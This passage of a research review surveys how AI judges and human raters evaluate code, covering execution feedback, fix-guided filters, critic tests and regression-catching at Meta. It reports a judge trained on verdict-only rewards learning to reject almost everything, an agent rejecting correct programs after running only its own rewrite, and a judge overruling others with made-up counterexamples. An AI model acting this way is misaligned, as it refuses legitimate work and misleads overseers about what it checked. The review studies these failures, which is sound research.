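When judges saw execution results, false rejection fell by 1.5 percentage points on the audited labels (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.7) and by 0.4 points on the adjudicated labels, which is not distinguishable from zero. The results changed many individual verdicts in both directions. Among judgments of correct programs on the audited labels, 96 rejections became acceptances and 57 acceptances became rejections. Acceptance of buggy programs also fell by half a point. Asking for only a verdict would have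 cut false rejection more than adding the results did.

The reason seems to be that the examples rarely tested the disputed behavior. A judge who objects that a function mishandles negative numbers learns nothing about that from seeing it succeed on 3 and 5. Farrag looked for inputs on which the original programs and the judges' proposed fixes gave different outputs. These included very large integers, accented text, fractions and lists with repeated values, none of which appeared in the printed examples.

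Jin and Chen had proposed a more aggressive use of execution. If a judge rejects a program and supplies a fix, a *fix-guided filter* runs both versions on the available tests and on extra generated inputs, and reconsiders the rejection:

- If both versions pass and behave identically, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter accepts the program.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also accepts the program.
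- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the supplied tests and may ask the judge again.

For the broken `gcd`, the original fails and the corrected version passes, so the rejection stands. For `common`, suppose the judge's fix keeps duplicates. If the tests include a list with duplicates, the fix fails and the filter discards the rejection. If only the generated inputs contain duplicates, the two versions give different answers, and the filter needs another source to determine which is right.

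In Jin and Chen's experiment, the filter cut average false rejection from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. It also accepted a few more buggy programs, mostly where the tests were not thorough. Farrag's version started with a much lower false rejection rate. It reversed 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs, which reduced the rate from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the share of buggy programs accepted rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. Replacing the benchmark's hidden tests with the examples in the requirements gave almost the same result.

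Many of the rejections that the filter did not reverse were correct. In 82 of them, the program and its fix had produced different outputs on some generated input. Farrag checked those inputs against the requirements and found that 64 were allowed. On these, the requirement supported the fix 57 times and the program labeled correct twice. The filter reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs that nobody had shown to be defective. Its headline number therefore understates its performance, because some defective programs were labeled correct.

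### Letting the judge run the code

A judge with its own tools could test a disputed case itself. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 of the HumanEval programs and permission to run code. It rejected every buggy program, but also 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). With the same prompt, the six judges without tools had rejected 9% of correct HumanEval programs.

The session logs help to explain this. The agent issued commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, all of which ended in a rejection. In 168 of them, it ran only its own rewrite of the program. It ran the program under review in one, and in the other two every attempt to run a program failed. A successful run of the rewrite shows that the rewrite works on the inputs tried, but doesn't show whether the original was broken. Someone who saw only that the agent had "run the code" before rejecting it could easily miss this.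 The comparison is exploratory, though. The agent differed from the other judges in its underlying model as well as its tools, and one of those judges, GPT-6 Luna, had rejected 17% of the correct programs without running anything.

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because the same model judged programming-contest solutions with and without a place to run code. The judge had to decide whether a program was correct and, if it rejected the program for anything but a compilation error, supply a way to generate a failing input. It saw neither the official tests nor a reference solution. In one test set, from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, two thirds of the programs were wrong, so rejecting everything would score 67%.

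The judge, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, scored 65% overall without tools and 71% with them. Nearly all of the gain came from the easier problems, where accuracy rose from 66% to 86%, while on the harder ones it rose only from 64.6% to 65.3%. In a second collection, which contained only faulty programs, the judge caught fewer of them with tools. Its catch rate fell from 87% to 72% on the easier part and from 88% to 67% on the harder part. The model probably ran some tests, found no failure and treated that as a sign of correctness, whereas without tools it had tended to judge any program faulty.

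Training improved accuracy much more than access to tools did. Deng and colleagues rewarded the model for each review on a scale up to 1. A correct rejection earned only 0.05 by itself, while an input that broke the program earned 0.75. This training raised accuracy on the Olympiad programs from 71% to 87%. In another run, which rewarded only correct verdicts, the model nearly stopped using its tools, and its accuracy on a separate set stayed between 56% and 58%. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could earn most of the reward by rejecting every program.

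Guo and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1 as a judge with tools, on small samples of 40 and 20 submissions. When it gave a verdict, it made fewer errors than their series of checks, but it gave one only about half the time. It ran fewer than one command per submission on average, so the experiment barely tested the effect of running code.

### Why the effects differ so much

The results range from a perfect score in Guo's upper bound to almost no improvement in Farrag's test with examples. Much of the difference comes from whether the check covered the disputed behavior. The official tests did, because they defined what counted as a correct patch. Passing the examples in a requirement shows only that a program handles the cases the requirement's author wrote down, and most plausible bugs arise in other cases. Generated tests could target the disputed behavior, but too many of them required incorrect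 behavior.

The judges in the two studies also had very different error rates before they saw execution results. GPT-4.1 rejected 62% of good patches when it had only unchecked notes, which left many errors for test results to correct. Farrag's judges rejected only 5.9% of correct programs on the adjudicated labels and caught nearly all the buggy ones. Stronger judges may have even less to gain. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs on the audited labels, and showing it the example results raised that rate by 2.4 points. But some of those answers came through different software, and without them the increase was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance. For Qwen 3.7 Plus, the results made no difference on average.

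The same thing can happen in mathematics. *ProofPatch* (2026) had an AI model judge whether mathematical statements in the formal language Lean were faithful to their originals in ordinary language. The judge was right 84.5% of the time without machine-checked evidence in its prompt and 84.0% of the time with it. The evidence refuted 47 statements or showed them to be contradictory, but the judge had flagged 40 of these without the evidence, so the evidence could correct it on at most seven.

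Those seven cases also show the value of not leaving the decision to the judge. When the *ProofPatch* researchers used the evidence to overrule the judge, they changed seven verdicts and improved five. Overall accuracy rose, but only to 84.7%. Jin and Chen's filter and the first three steps of Guo's system also act on results directly.

An AI judge may miss a fault even when the evidence it reads contains everything needed to find it. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), researchers planted 553 faults in material based mainly on two research papers and gave AI judges the same recorded evidence as an ordinary checking program. The program found all 553 faults, while one judge found 342 and another, which had a calculator, found 319. Scoring explains part of the gap, because in 127 of the first judge's 211 misses it correctly rejected the claim but pointed to a different discrepancy. In those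 cases the verdict was still useful, but the explanation would not have helped a developer fix the planted fault.

These explanations rest on comparisons between studies that differ in many ways, including the models, the code and the baseline. A proper test would vary how relevant the check is while keeping the judge and the programs the same.

### What happens when the judge receives a flag

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given AI judges the same reported flaw once with prose and once with a test, though a few come close.

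Guo and colleagues took 15 correct patches, removed one branch of the logic from each and added a note naming the missing piece. Llama's catch rate rose from 7% to 100%, and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%. An empty section in the same format had no such effect. These judges therefore accepted true flags without any executable evidence. But the test included no matching set of false notes, so a judge that believed every note would also have scored 100%. When a model proposed the missing pieces for real patches and its proposals went unchecked, the false alarms returned.

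In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to look for bugs in 20 open-source projects and had a panel of other AI models judge a sample of about 900 findings. Each judge had the code and the bug report, and had to produce a proof of concept that triggered the bug with realistic input. If the first two judges disagreed, two stronger ones took over, and if those disagreed too, the finding counted as inconclusive.

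The panel confirmed 96% of the findings that matched bugs the projects' maintainers later fixed. That is close to a confirmation rate for true flags, but it leaves out inconclusive cases, and some of the maintainers' "bugs" were probably misclassified. The panel also confirmed 84% of the other findings. To check the panel, the researchers graded 180 findings by hand without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 findings that neither side found inconclusive. Paina and colleagues did not include a set of flags known to be false, so they could not measure a matching false-confirmation rate. They also did not ask a second panel to judge the same reports by reading alone, which would have shown what the proofs of concept contributed.

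*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied how well judges decide from prose arguments. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming-contest problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic's objection might include an input on which the solution would supposedly fail, but the judge did not see the result of running the solution.

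With Qwen models in all three roles, reading the critic's opening statement made the judge 35 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution and slightly more likely to accept a right one. With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, the critic brought no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked what the critic said. In a sample of transcripts that ended in a correct verdict, the Qwen judge had worked through the problem itself in 94% of cases without a critic and 97% with one. The GPT-OSS judge did so in 67% of cases without a critic and 16% with one, because it tended to summarize the critic's view instead of testing it. The benefit of the Qwen critic also shrank by about three quarters when a larger Qwen model was the judge, since that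 model did better alone.

Checking solutions by hand also introduced errors. The judge was instructed to trace an example and to name a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution. In some rounds, the proposer and the critic agreed that a solution was right, but the smaller Qwen judge overruled them with a made-up counterexample, often one whose trace contained an arithmetic mistake. Running the solution on that input would have exposed the mistake.

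## Do human raters decide better when they see tests and program behavior?

A rater who receives a failing test still has to decide whether its expected result is right, and programmers often get this wrong. In July 2026, Kaufman and Murali reported an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by older OpenAI models. Each question showed a short function, a description of what it should do, and an assertion about its return value. Participants had to assume the function was correct and decide whether the assertion described its behavior accurately. The researchers classed an assertion as incorrect if it would reject at least one correct result, as the critic's test of `common` does.

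Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones (p < 0.001), the latter being about the rate expected from guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion or their own answer was correct. The researchers found no sign that experience helped.

This matters for AI flags because a false flag's failing test often asserts an incorrect expected result. If raters accept a flag whenever they accept its assertion, the experiment implies that they would confirm 74% of real flaws and 51% of false ones. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.4, so a rater's acceptance would be only weak evidence that the flaw was real.

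Those are only rough guesses, because a real rater would see the assertion fail, which might make them examine it more closely or might convince them that the code is broken. They also couldn't assume that the code was correct. And the assertions in the experiment were general formulas, while a critic's test usually contains one specific case.

The function `common` comes from this experiment and shows how much the last difference could matter. Of the participants who saw a correct assertion about it, 92% accepted it. Only 10% of those who saw the following incorrect one rejected it:

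```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the list that the function returned. For the lists in the critic's test, the expression on the right produces [1, 1] instead of [1], so the assertion fails. Nine out of ten programmers therefore overlooked the mistake behind the critic's false flag. They might have spotted it more easily in the critic's own test, which states the expected result. However, `common` had the widest gap of the 26 functions. The pattern reversed for `match_parens`, where 82% rejected the incorrect assertion but just 18% accepted the correct one.

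### How the programmers read the assertions

Kaufman and Murali ran the experiment as an online survey and do not say whether participants could run the code. Participants probably ran little of it, since they spent an average of just over two minutes on each question. The researchers also watched ten other programmers think aloud and identified five ways the programmers judged assertions, none of which involved running anything. The results are therefore best taken as evidence about how people judge assertions by reading them.

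Running the code would have exposed some of the incorrect assertions, because participants knew that the function was right. If `common` is correct and the assertion fails on a list with a repeated element, the assertion must be wrong. But a rater judging a flag can't assume that the function is right, so rerunning the critic's test would not show whether the function or the test is wrong.

A counterexample to the *assertion*, such as a correct result that it rejects, would help this rater. In the think-aloud sessions, programmers used such cases in 18 of the 29 judgments in which they thought an assertion was incorrect. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the case to confirm it. A rater who finds a critic's test plausible may never look for the case that would discredit it. This explanation fits the timing in the main experiment, where participants who rejected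 an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average and those who accepted one took 97.

The researchers had predicted that explanations in ordinary language would improve people's judgments. They wrote or generated four comments for each assertion. One matched the assertion exactly, one was too strict, one left something out, and one did both. Some participants saw no comment. Overall, the comments made no difference to accuracy, and even the exact ones did not help significantly.

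Participants who saw incomplete comments were less accurate than those who saw exact comments (p = 0.037) and more confident than those who saw no comment (p = 0.005). For the correct assertion about `common`, the incomplete comment said that the returned elements appear in both lists and are sorted, but left out that they are unique, so a rater who relied on it would have missed the detail that settles the dispute. These comments only described an assertion, however, and a prose critique of the code might affect people differently.

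An earlier experiment also found that people struggle to assess assertions unaided. In *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people whether assertions in Java programs would reject correct behavior, accept faulty behavior, or do neither. The participants were right 29% of the time. This task was harder than the one in the 2026 experiment because participants had to identify the kind of error as well as notice it.

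In a second experiment, Jahangirova and colleagues had 29 other participants repair faulty assertions, some with counterexamples from a tool and some without. In one of the paper's examples, a function subtracts y from x, with an assertion that the result never equals x. The tool found a counterexample, x = 1,057 and y = 0. With the tool, 33% of the repaired assertions were fully correct, compared with 21% without it. Participants knew from the start what kind of error the assertion contained, so the experiment measured whether counterexamples help people fix a known fault, not whether they help people decide if there is one.

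### Judging one output instead of a program

A rater who is given a specific test has to judge only one answer. The experiments on this used models that are now far out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated them with current ones. Newer models make fewer and probably subtler mistakes, so the older results may overstate how easily people can find those mistakes.

In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL, a language for searching databases. The students saw requests in English, such as a request for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, had written several possible SQL queries for each request.

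One query, meant to find students with both a dog and a cat, listed the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then kept the names on both lists. An expert reading the query could easily miss the mistake. But suppose the database contains only Alice Jones, who has a dog, and Alice Smith, who has a cat. The query returns "Alice", although neither student has both pets. Participants didn't have to read a query; they saw a small database like this one and picked the result that answered the request from several options.

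They picked correctly 72% of the time, so a single answer was far from decisive. Zhong and colleagues therefore used each answer to update the probability that a query was right:

new probability ∝ old probability × P(this answer | the query is right)

For example, suppose Codex assigns a probability of 60% to query A and 40% to query B, and the queries return different results. The researchers initially assumed that people answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random. If the options are A's result, B's result and "none of the above", a person has an 80% chance of picking the right one and a 10% chance of picking each wrong one. When someone picks B's result, A's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B's becomes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the probability that B is right rises from 40% to 84%.

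After two or three people had each answered about two questions per request, the query with the highest probability was correct for 75% of the 240 requests, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice (p < 0.001). The database experts who had originally labeled the requests were also right 75% of the time. The comparison with the experts may slightly favor the students, because two of the researchers had used the same system of small databases to decide which queries were correct.

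The experiment shows that people can contribute useful judgments about code they cannot read. The baseline was Codex working alone, and no participants judged the queries from written explanations, so the results do not show that outputs work better than prose.

The choice of input also matters. To find a useful database, the researchers generated large random ones, kept the one that best distinguished the candidate queries, and removed records while trying to preserve the difference. In a simulation with a person who never made mistakes, up to three questions about such databases, which contained ten records in total, led to the right query 91% of the time. One question about the original sample database led to the right query 86% of the time, but those databases averaged 33,295 records, far too many for a person to check.

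Even small cases could be difficult. Some participants complained about having to add 170,115 and 50,456, a problem that smaller numbers would fix. Others didn't know how to count "the number of friends Kyle has" when there were two students named Kyle, and only the person who made the request could say what it meant.

### When tests narrow the choice

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach with people who could read the programs. Their system, TiCoder, asks a programmer about AI-generated tests and uses the answers to remove unsuitable programs. Fifteen programmers each completed three tasks. Each task had five programs, four of them buggy, and participants had to identify the correct one if they thought there was one.

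Each participant used a different assistant for each task. With the first assistant, participants saw all five programs. With the second, they saw two tests and said whether each should pass, and the assistant then removed the programs that behaved differently. With the third, they saw only the inputs and gave the expected results before the assistant removed programs.

| Assistant | Correct answers | Average time | Mental workload (0–100) |
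|---|---|---|---|
| Displays all five programs | 40% | 328 s | 45 |
| Asks whether two tests should pass | 84% | 284 s | 28 |
| Asks for the results of two tests | 64% | 254 s | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the improvement to 64% was not. Participants reported a lower workload with both kinds of test, but the differences in time could have been due to chance.

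All participants could copy the programs into a programming environment and run them, so the tests offered more than the ability to run code. But participants who judged the tests correctly also had only three or four programs left to inspect instead of five. This raised the chance of picking the correct program at random from 20% to between 25% and 33%, an increase too small to explain most of the gain. Participants may also have examined each remaining program more carefully. The experiment can't separate these effects from the value of seeing a test.

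The study does provide some evidence of how people respond to someone else's expected result. One task was to find the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer agreed that it should pass. When the answer was hidden, half of the participants wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people shown a test that expected 3 might not have caught the mistake. If so, seeing a critic's proposed answer would help raters confirm true flaws but would also mislead them about false ones.

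But participants did reject some wrong answers. In a task about strings of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, one generated test expected the program to accept "Hello_world". Every participant the assistant asked about that test said it should fail. The capital letter made the mistake fairly obvious. A missing 0 is much harder to notice when one is looking for a gap between the listed numbers.

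TiCoder also recovers from mistakes less well than the system for database queries. If a programmer misjudges a test, TiCoder removes every correct program, and the programmer can then succeed only by saying that none of the remaining programs is right. A critic's developers could avoid this by treating a rater's answer as evidence rather than a final verdict, or by letting the rater skip a test.

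### Seeing the program run

Raters who can run code may still not run it, or may not try an input that exposes a bug. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, three participants failed the string task when they had all five programs and no supplied tests. One ran nothing, and the other two wrote their own tests, but none exposed the bug.

Everyday habits suggest a similar problem. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who write code with AI, 53% said they ran the code to see whether it worked without errors. Another 23% mentioned inspecting the output, 19% mentioned reading the code, and only 3% mentioned unit tests or a test suite. Checking only for errors would miss any bug that produces a plausible but wrong answer. Respondents chose which methods to mention, so the survey may understate how often researchers write tests.

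Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, studied a way to make running code almost effortless. In live programming, the editor runs the code continuously and displays the values of variables next to each line. Eight participants used an editor with this feature. Nine others used the same editor without it, but could press a button to run the code and add commands to print any value they wanted, so both groups had access to the same information.

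Participants worked on two tasks, each with five AI suggestions. In the first, the program had to find the most common pair of neighboring letters in a string, breaking ties alphabetically. None of the suggestions was correct. In the second, the program had to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct.

All six failures to validate the suggestions were among participants without live values. Three people accepted a program for the letter task that handled ties incorrectly, and three ran out of time on the dog task before they finished checking. On each task, three of the nine participants without live values failed, compared with none of the eight who had them, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.206).

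One participant failed both tasks, so the six failures involved five people. Comparing five of nine participants with none of eight gives p ≈ 0.03. This result is more suggestive, but it combines two kinds of failure, and nobody planned the comparison before seeing the results. The study had only 17 participants, so it justifies running a larger one but is not good evidence of an effect.

Of the three people who accepted a bad program for the letter task, one never ran it. The other two ran a single suggestion and didn't notice that two pairs had the same count. One of those two also relied on a comment in the program that ties were resolved alphabetically, which the code didn't do. Five of the eight people with live values discovered the problem because they could see the tied counts as the program ran, but only one person in the other group found it from intermediate values.

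This suggests that a critic should show a rater where a result comes from as well as what it is. An unexpected letter pair at the end of a run means little to someone who doesn't know which pair is right, but the two equal counts point directly to the rule about ties. However, live values reduced the reported workload only for the dog task, where people had to deal with unfamiliar library functions, and not for the letter task. Ferdowsi and colleagues suspect that most of the effort in the letter task went into repairing the program after people had found the bug.

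### Adding an explanation to a failing test

Most critics that produce tests also explain them. To see whether the explanation helps, an experiment should give every participant the same test and vary only the explanation. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023) came close to this design in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, but their participants judged repairs rather than reported bugs.

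The AutoSD system starts with a buggy program and a failing test. An AI model proposes a hypothesis about the cause and an experiment to check it, such as printing a variable or changing a line and rerunning the test. A debugger runs the experiment, and the model uses the result to decide whether the hypothesis was right. It can repeat this process up to three times before writing a patch. The record of hypotheses and results serves as an explanation.

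In one case, the patch converted some text to lowercase, which might look arbitrary to a reviewer. The explanation included the value the debugger had found, a web header spelled "Chunked" where the program expected "chunked", so a participant could see at once why the change was relevant.

Twenty people, six of them professional developers, judged whether patches were correct. Each saw six patches, with explanations for a random three. They always saw the buggy code and the failing test, and every patch made that test pass. The test therefore showed that the original code had a bug, but not which patches were correct.

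People judged seven of the 12 patches more accurately with explanations and two less accurately, in about the same time. Five of the seven improvements came from the six bugs in real software. Only about five people judged each patch with an explanation and five without, so one person's answer could change the accuracy for a patch by about 20 percentage points. The effect on accuracy was statistically significant in an overall test added in a later journal version (p < 0.05).

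This result is more encouraging than the one for comments on assertions, possibly because AutoSD's explanations contained values from running the program. More than 90% of the students said these values increased their trust. But the explanations combined prose with execution results, and no group saw only one or the other, so the experiment can't show which helped.

Greater trust does not always improve decisions, either. Explanations lowered accuracy on two patches. On one, the participants who answered incorrectly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning with little scrutiny. On the other, people became more cautious and said they needed more information. Kang and colleagues also found that only one of the six professional developers was satisfied with the explanations. Some wanted the explanations to refer to the software's specification or business rules. They said that without this, they had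 to verify the explanations carefully and still gained little.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have shown human raters a mix of true and false flags from an AI critic and randomly varied whether each flag came with prose or a failing test. A company therefore cannot learn from existing studies how much its raters' confirmation and false-confirmation rates would change if its critic started attaching tests.

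A good experiment would separate the ways a test might help. Some raters could read the test without running it, and others could run it. A third group could see only the input and two possible results, one from the program and one from the critic, without knowing which was which. This would prevent raters from simply agreeing with the critic's expected result, as people may have done with the missing number. The false flags would also need tests as plausible as the critic's test of `common`. If those tests crashed because of a missing library, raters could reject the flags without judging the expected result.

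The closest available comparison involves a conventional bug-finding program rather than an AI critic. Professional programmers examined its reports on 11 short programs and decided whether each was a real bug or a false alarm. When they investigated the reports by themselves, they judged an average of 34% of the real bugs and 49% of the false alarms to be real, so their acceptance was evidence against a bug.

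In the other condition, the bug finder identified a fact about the program that would settle whether a reported bug was real. People answered a short yes-or-no question about that fact, such as whether a variable is always at least zero after a certain loop, and the bug finder drew the conclusion from their answer. This confirmed 89% of the real bugs and only 8% of the false alarms, a likelihood ratio of about 11, compared with 0.7 for people working alone. The average time fell from nearly five minutes to less than one.

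The programmers in that experiment answered questions instead of examining failing tests, and software derived the verdict from their answers. An AI critic could do the same for `common` by asking whether the function should return [1] or [1, 1] when the description calls for unique elements. It would have to ask without hinting at an answer.

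## When does a failing test reveal a wrong test instead of wrong code?

Suppose an earlier version of `common` kept duplicates and returned [1, 1] for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. A developer then rewrites it to return each common element once. A critic that treats the old behavior as correct writes `assert common([1, 1, 2], [1, 4]) == [1, 1]`, which passes on the old version and fails on the new one. The test runs as reported, on the real function, and proves that the rewrite changed the function's behavior. But the developer wanted that change, so the test is wrong.

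An earlier version of a program is a misleading oracle whenever the developer meant to change its behavior. A small count in *DiffTestGen* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The paper describes a tool that generates tests to tell two versions of a program apart. In 70 changes to Python projects, the tool found a difference in behavior that two comparison tools had missed. An AI classifier compared these differences with the developers' descriptions of their changes and labeled seven of the changes as *regressions*, meaning that they broke something that used to work. The researchers checked those seven by hand and found that five were real bugs. The classifier may have missed other regressions, but most of the differences were probably intended.

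### How Meta generates tests that are meant to fail

Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that looks for regressions in the code behind Meta's services. Each night it examines the previous day's riskiest code changes in five steps:

1. An AI model infers what the developer intended from the code and from the title and summary of the change.
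2. The model lists the risks, or ways in which an attempt to do this could go wrong.
3. For each risk, it edits the old version to create a faulty variant with that mistake in it.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on a faulty variant.
5. The system runs these tests on the developer's actual change and keeps the ones that fail.

The faulty variants are used only to target the tests at plausible mistakes. A test that can distinguish the old code from one of these variants might fail if the developer made a similar mistake.

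Becker and colleagues use the term *weak catch* for a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one. If it fails because the new version has a bug, it is also a *strong catch*. The test of `common` is therefore a weak catch but not a strong one. A computer can identify weak catches by running tests, but identifying a strong catch requires knowing what the program should do.

The researchers compared this method with a simpler one that skips the inference and treats the developer's change as if it were a faulty variant. They also tried Meta's existing test generators, which know nothing about the change. In total, they analyzed 22,126 tests:

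| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Share of changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded tests that already failed on the change | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | – |
| Existing generator that uses faulty variants | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Existing generator, only tests that reach untested code | 1,440 | 14 | 1.0% | – |
| Existing generator, any test that passes on the old version | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
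| Treats the change as faulty | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Infers intent and risks | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Becker and colleagues say that the two methods that use the change produced about four times as many weak catches as the existing generators, but that ratio depends on which generator is the baseline. The generator that accepted any passing test did nearly as well as the simpler of the two new methods. Inferring intent and risks made a bigger difference. That result still counts only weak catches, so the table doesn't show which method finds the most bugs.

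### Sorting false alarms from bugs

To learn why tests fail when there is no bug, Meta's engineers went through 600 weak catches by hand. Several causes kept coming up:

- The test replaced part of the system with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns prepared answers, and the mock behaved incorrectly.
- The test depended on implementation details, such as the order of entries in a data structure or how many times one function calls another. A harmless rewrite can break such a test.
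- The developer had intended the change, for example by removing a variable or adding a placeholder that raises an error until someone writes the real function.
- The testing equipment failed, for example because a web server was down.

The engineers turned these patterns into rules for recognizing false alarms and also wrote rules for recognizing likely bugs. One of the bug rules flags a value that flips from true to false although nobody edited the expression that defines it. Another applies when a developer says that a change only reorganizes the code, so any change in behavior is suspicious. These rules work because they compare the failure with what the developer was trying to do.

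Three AI models also read each test, the failure, the code change and the inferred intent, and rated how likely the change in behavior was to be unexpected. Meta discarded the catches with the lowest scores, which cut the amount people had to review by about 70%.

When the AI models confidently called a catch a false alarm, they were right more than 98% of the time. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this figure means little, because nearly all of the catches were false alarms. If only 12 of the 600 had been real bugs, for example, a filter that dismissed every catch would have been right 98% of the time and missed every bug. The important number is how many real bugs the filter discarded, which the researchers believe was none, though they give no count.

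### Asking about the behavior before showing the test

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about weak catches that looked promising. Eight of them (19.5%, 95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 34%) confirmed a real bug, and four of the bugs would have caused serious failures if they had reached users. Even after people had picked out the most convincing failures, about four in five were false alarms. The system concentrated on risky changes, so the share of real bugs might be lower among ordinary ones.

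The 19.5% is the share of flags that the engineers judged to be true, not a confirmation rate. Becker and colleagues report no separate check of the 33 changes that engineers called intended. If an engineer was wrong about one of these, a real bug would have been counted as a false alarm.

The engineers first received a chat message that described how the program's behavior had changed and asked whether they had intended it. The change might be, for example, that an expression used to be true and was now false. Only engineers who were surprised by the change needed to look at the test. In a public description of the system, Meta (2026) presents this as a major benefit, because engineers get feedback "without the need to read or write test code".

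The main reason for asking first is to reduce the time spent on false alarms. The person who has just written a change usually knows what it was for and can quickly answer a simple question about it. Engineers at Meta took at most a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. If there are four false alarms for every real bug, dismissing them takes 12 minutes per bug at three minutes each, but two hours at half an hour each. Becker and colleagues estimate that they can tolerate about ten times as many false alarms per bug when the question is about a true-or-false value as when it is about the order of elements in a large data structure. Their rules therefore give a higher score to failures that an engineer could easily dismiss.

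Asking about behavior may also lead to better answers, because programmers often fail to notice when a proposed expected result is wrong, and the question doesn't propose one. But an engineer in a hurry can easily reply that a change was expected without thinking about it. Meta's preference for questions is based on experience, since it did not randomly assign some engineers to see the test first.

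Other tools try to work out the answer without asking anyone. *Testora* (2025) describes a tool that compares a change in behavior with the developers' description and discussion of the code change. If the two don't match, it returns a test and an explanation. In *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model list which behavior should change and which should stay the same before it generated any tests. In one case, a developer wanted a video downloader to skip dead links. The model listed that posts with working videos should still download as before. A test of this passed on the old version and failed on the new one, because the new check also rejected working links.

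This method achieved an F1 score of at most 0.61 on 154 code changes, half of which were regressions. F1 combines the share of reported regressions that are real with the share of real regressions that the method reports. Calling all 154 changes regressions would have scored 0.67, but would not have distinguished regressions from other changes. The method looks better in the field, where it found nine reproducible bug candidates among 1,459 recently accepted changes, and the projects' maintainers confirmed eight.

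### Testing a general rule

A critic can avoid relying on an old version by testing whether the program obeys a general rule. In *property-based testing*, a tester writes a rule, or property, that should hold for every allowed input, and a tool generates many inputs to find one that breaks it. For `gcd`, the rule might be that the result divides both numbers, and for `common`, that no element appears twice in the result. The tester doesn't have to work out the right answer for each input, but if the rule is wrong, the tool will produce "counterexamples" to correct code.

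Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an AI agent using Claude Opus 4.1 look for bugs in 100 Python packages. The agent read each package's code and documentation, chose properties the package seemed to promise, and tested them. When a test failed, it had to consider whether the input was realistic and whether the package really claimed the property. If it still thought the failure was a bug, it wrote a report with the failing test, the input and a short script to reproduce the failure.

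The agent wrote 984 reports, and two of the researchers reviewed 50 drawn at random from the 80% that an AI grader had scored highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. So 44% of the sample described no real bug, even though the agent had run the tests and then questioned its own conclusions. Invalid reports may be more common among all 984, because the sample left out the 20% that the grader had scored lowest.

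Two of the reports show how hard it can be to tell a good property from a bad one. The agent tested whether NumPy ever returned negative random numbers from a Wald distribution, which is defined only for positive values. NumPy did when the mean was very large, and the developers accepted a fix. The agent also tested whether a function in the dateutil package always placed Easter on a Sunday. For the year 2480 in the Julian calendar, the function returned April 19, which was a Friday according to Python.

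dateutil's maintainers replied that the behavior that violated the second property was intended, though they agreed that it was confusing. The property sounds at least as safe as the first, but the function had returned a Julian date, and Python had worked out the weekday as if the date were Gregorian. April 19, 2480 in the Julian calendar is May 5 in the Gregorian calendar, which is a Sunday. The agent's report included this date as the result for Orthodox Easter, but listed it as another error because it fell in May.

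Maaz and colleagues then wrote a stricter scoring guide and had Claude grade all the reports again. Of the 21 that received full marks, 18 were valid, and 17 of those were worth reporting. Ranking can therefore help a rater find the better reports, even when every report comes with a failing test. But the researchers reviewed only reports with full marks, so they knew each had scored well, which may have made them more generous.

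### When raters disagree about the same failure

Before they discussed the 50 reports, the two reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If each reviewer called 56% of the reports valid, they would agree by chance 0.56² + 0.44² = 51% of the time. A kappa of 0.31 would then mean that they agreed on about 66% of the reports and disagreed on about 17 of the 50. The sample is small, so under the same assumption the true kappa could plausibly be from about 0.04 to 0.58.

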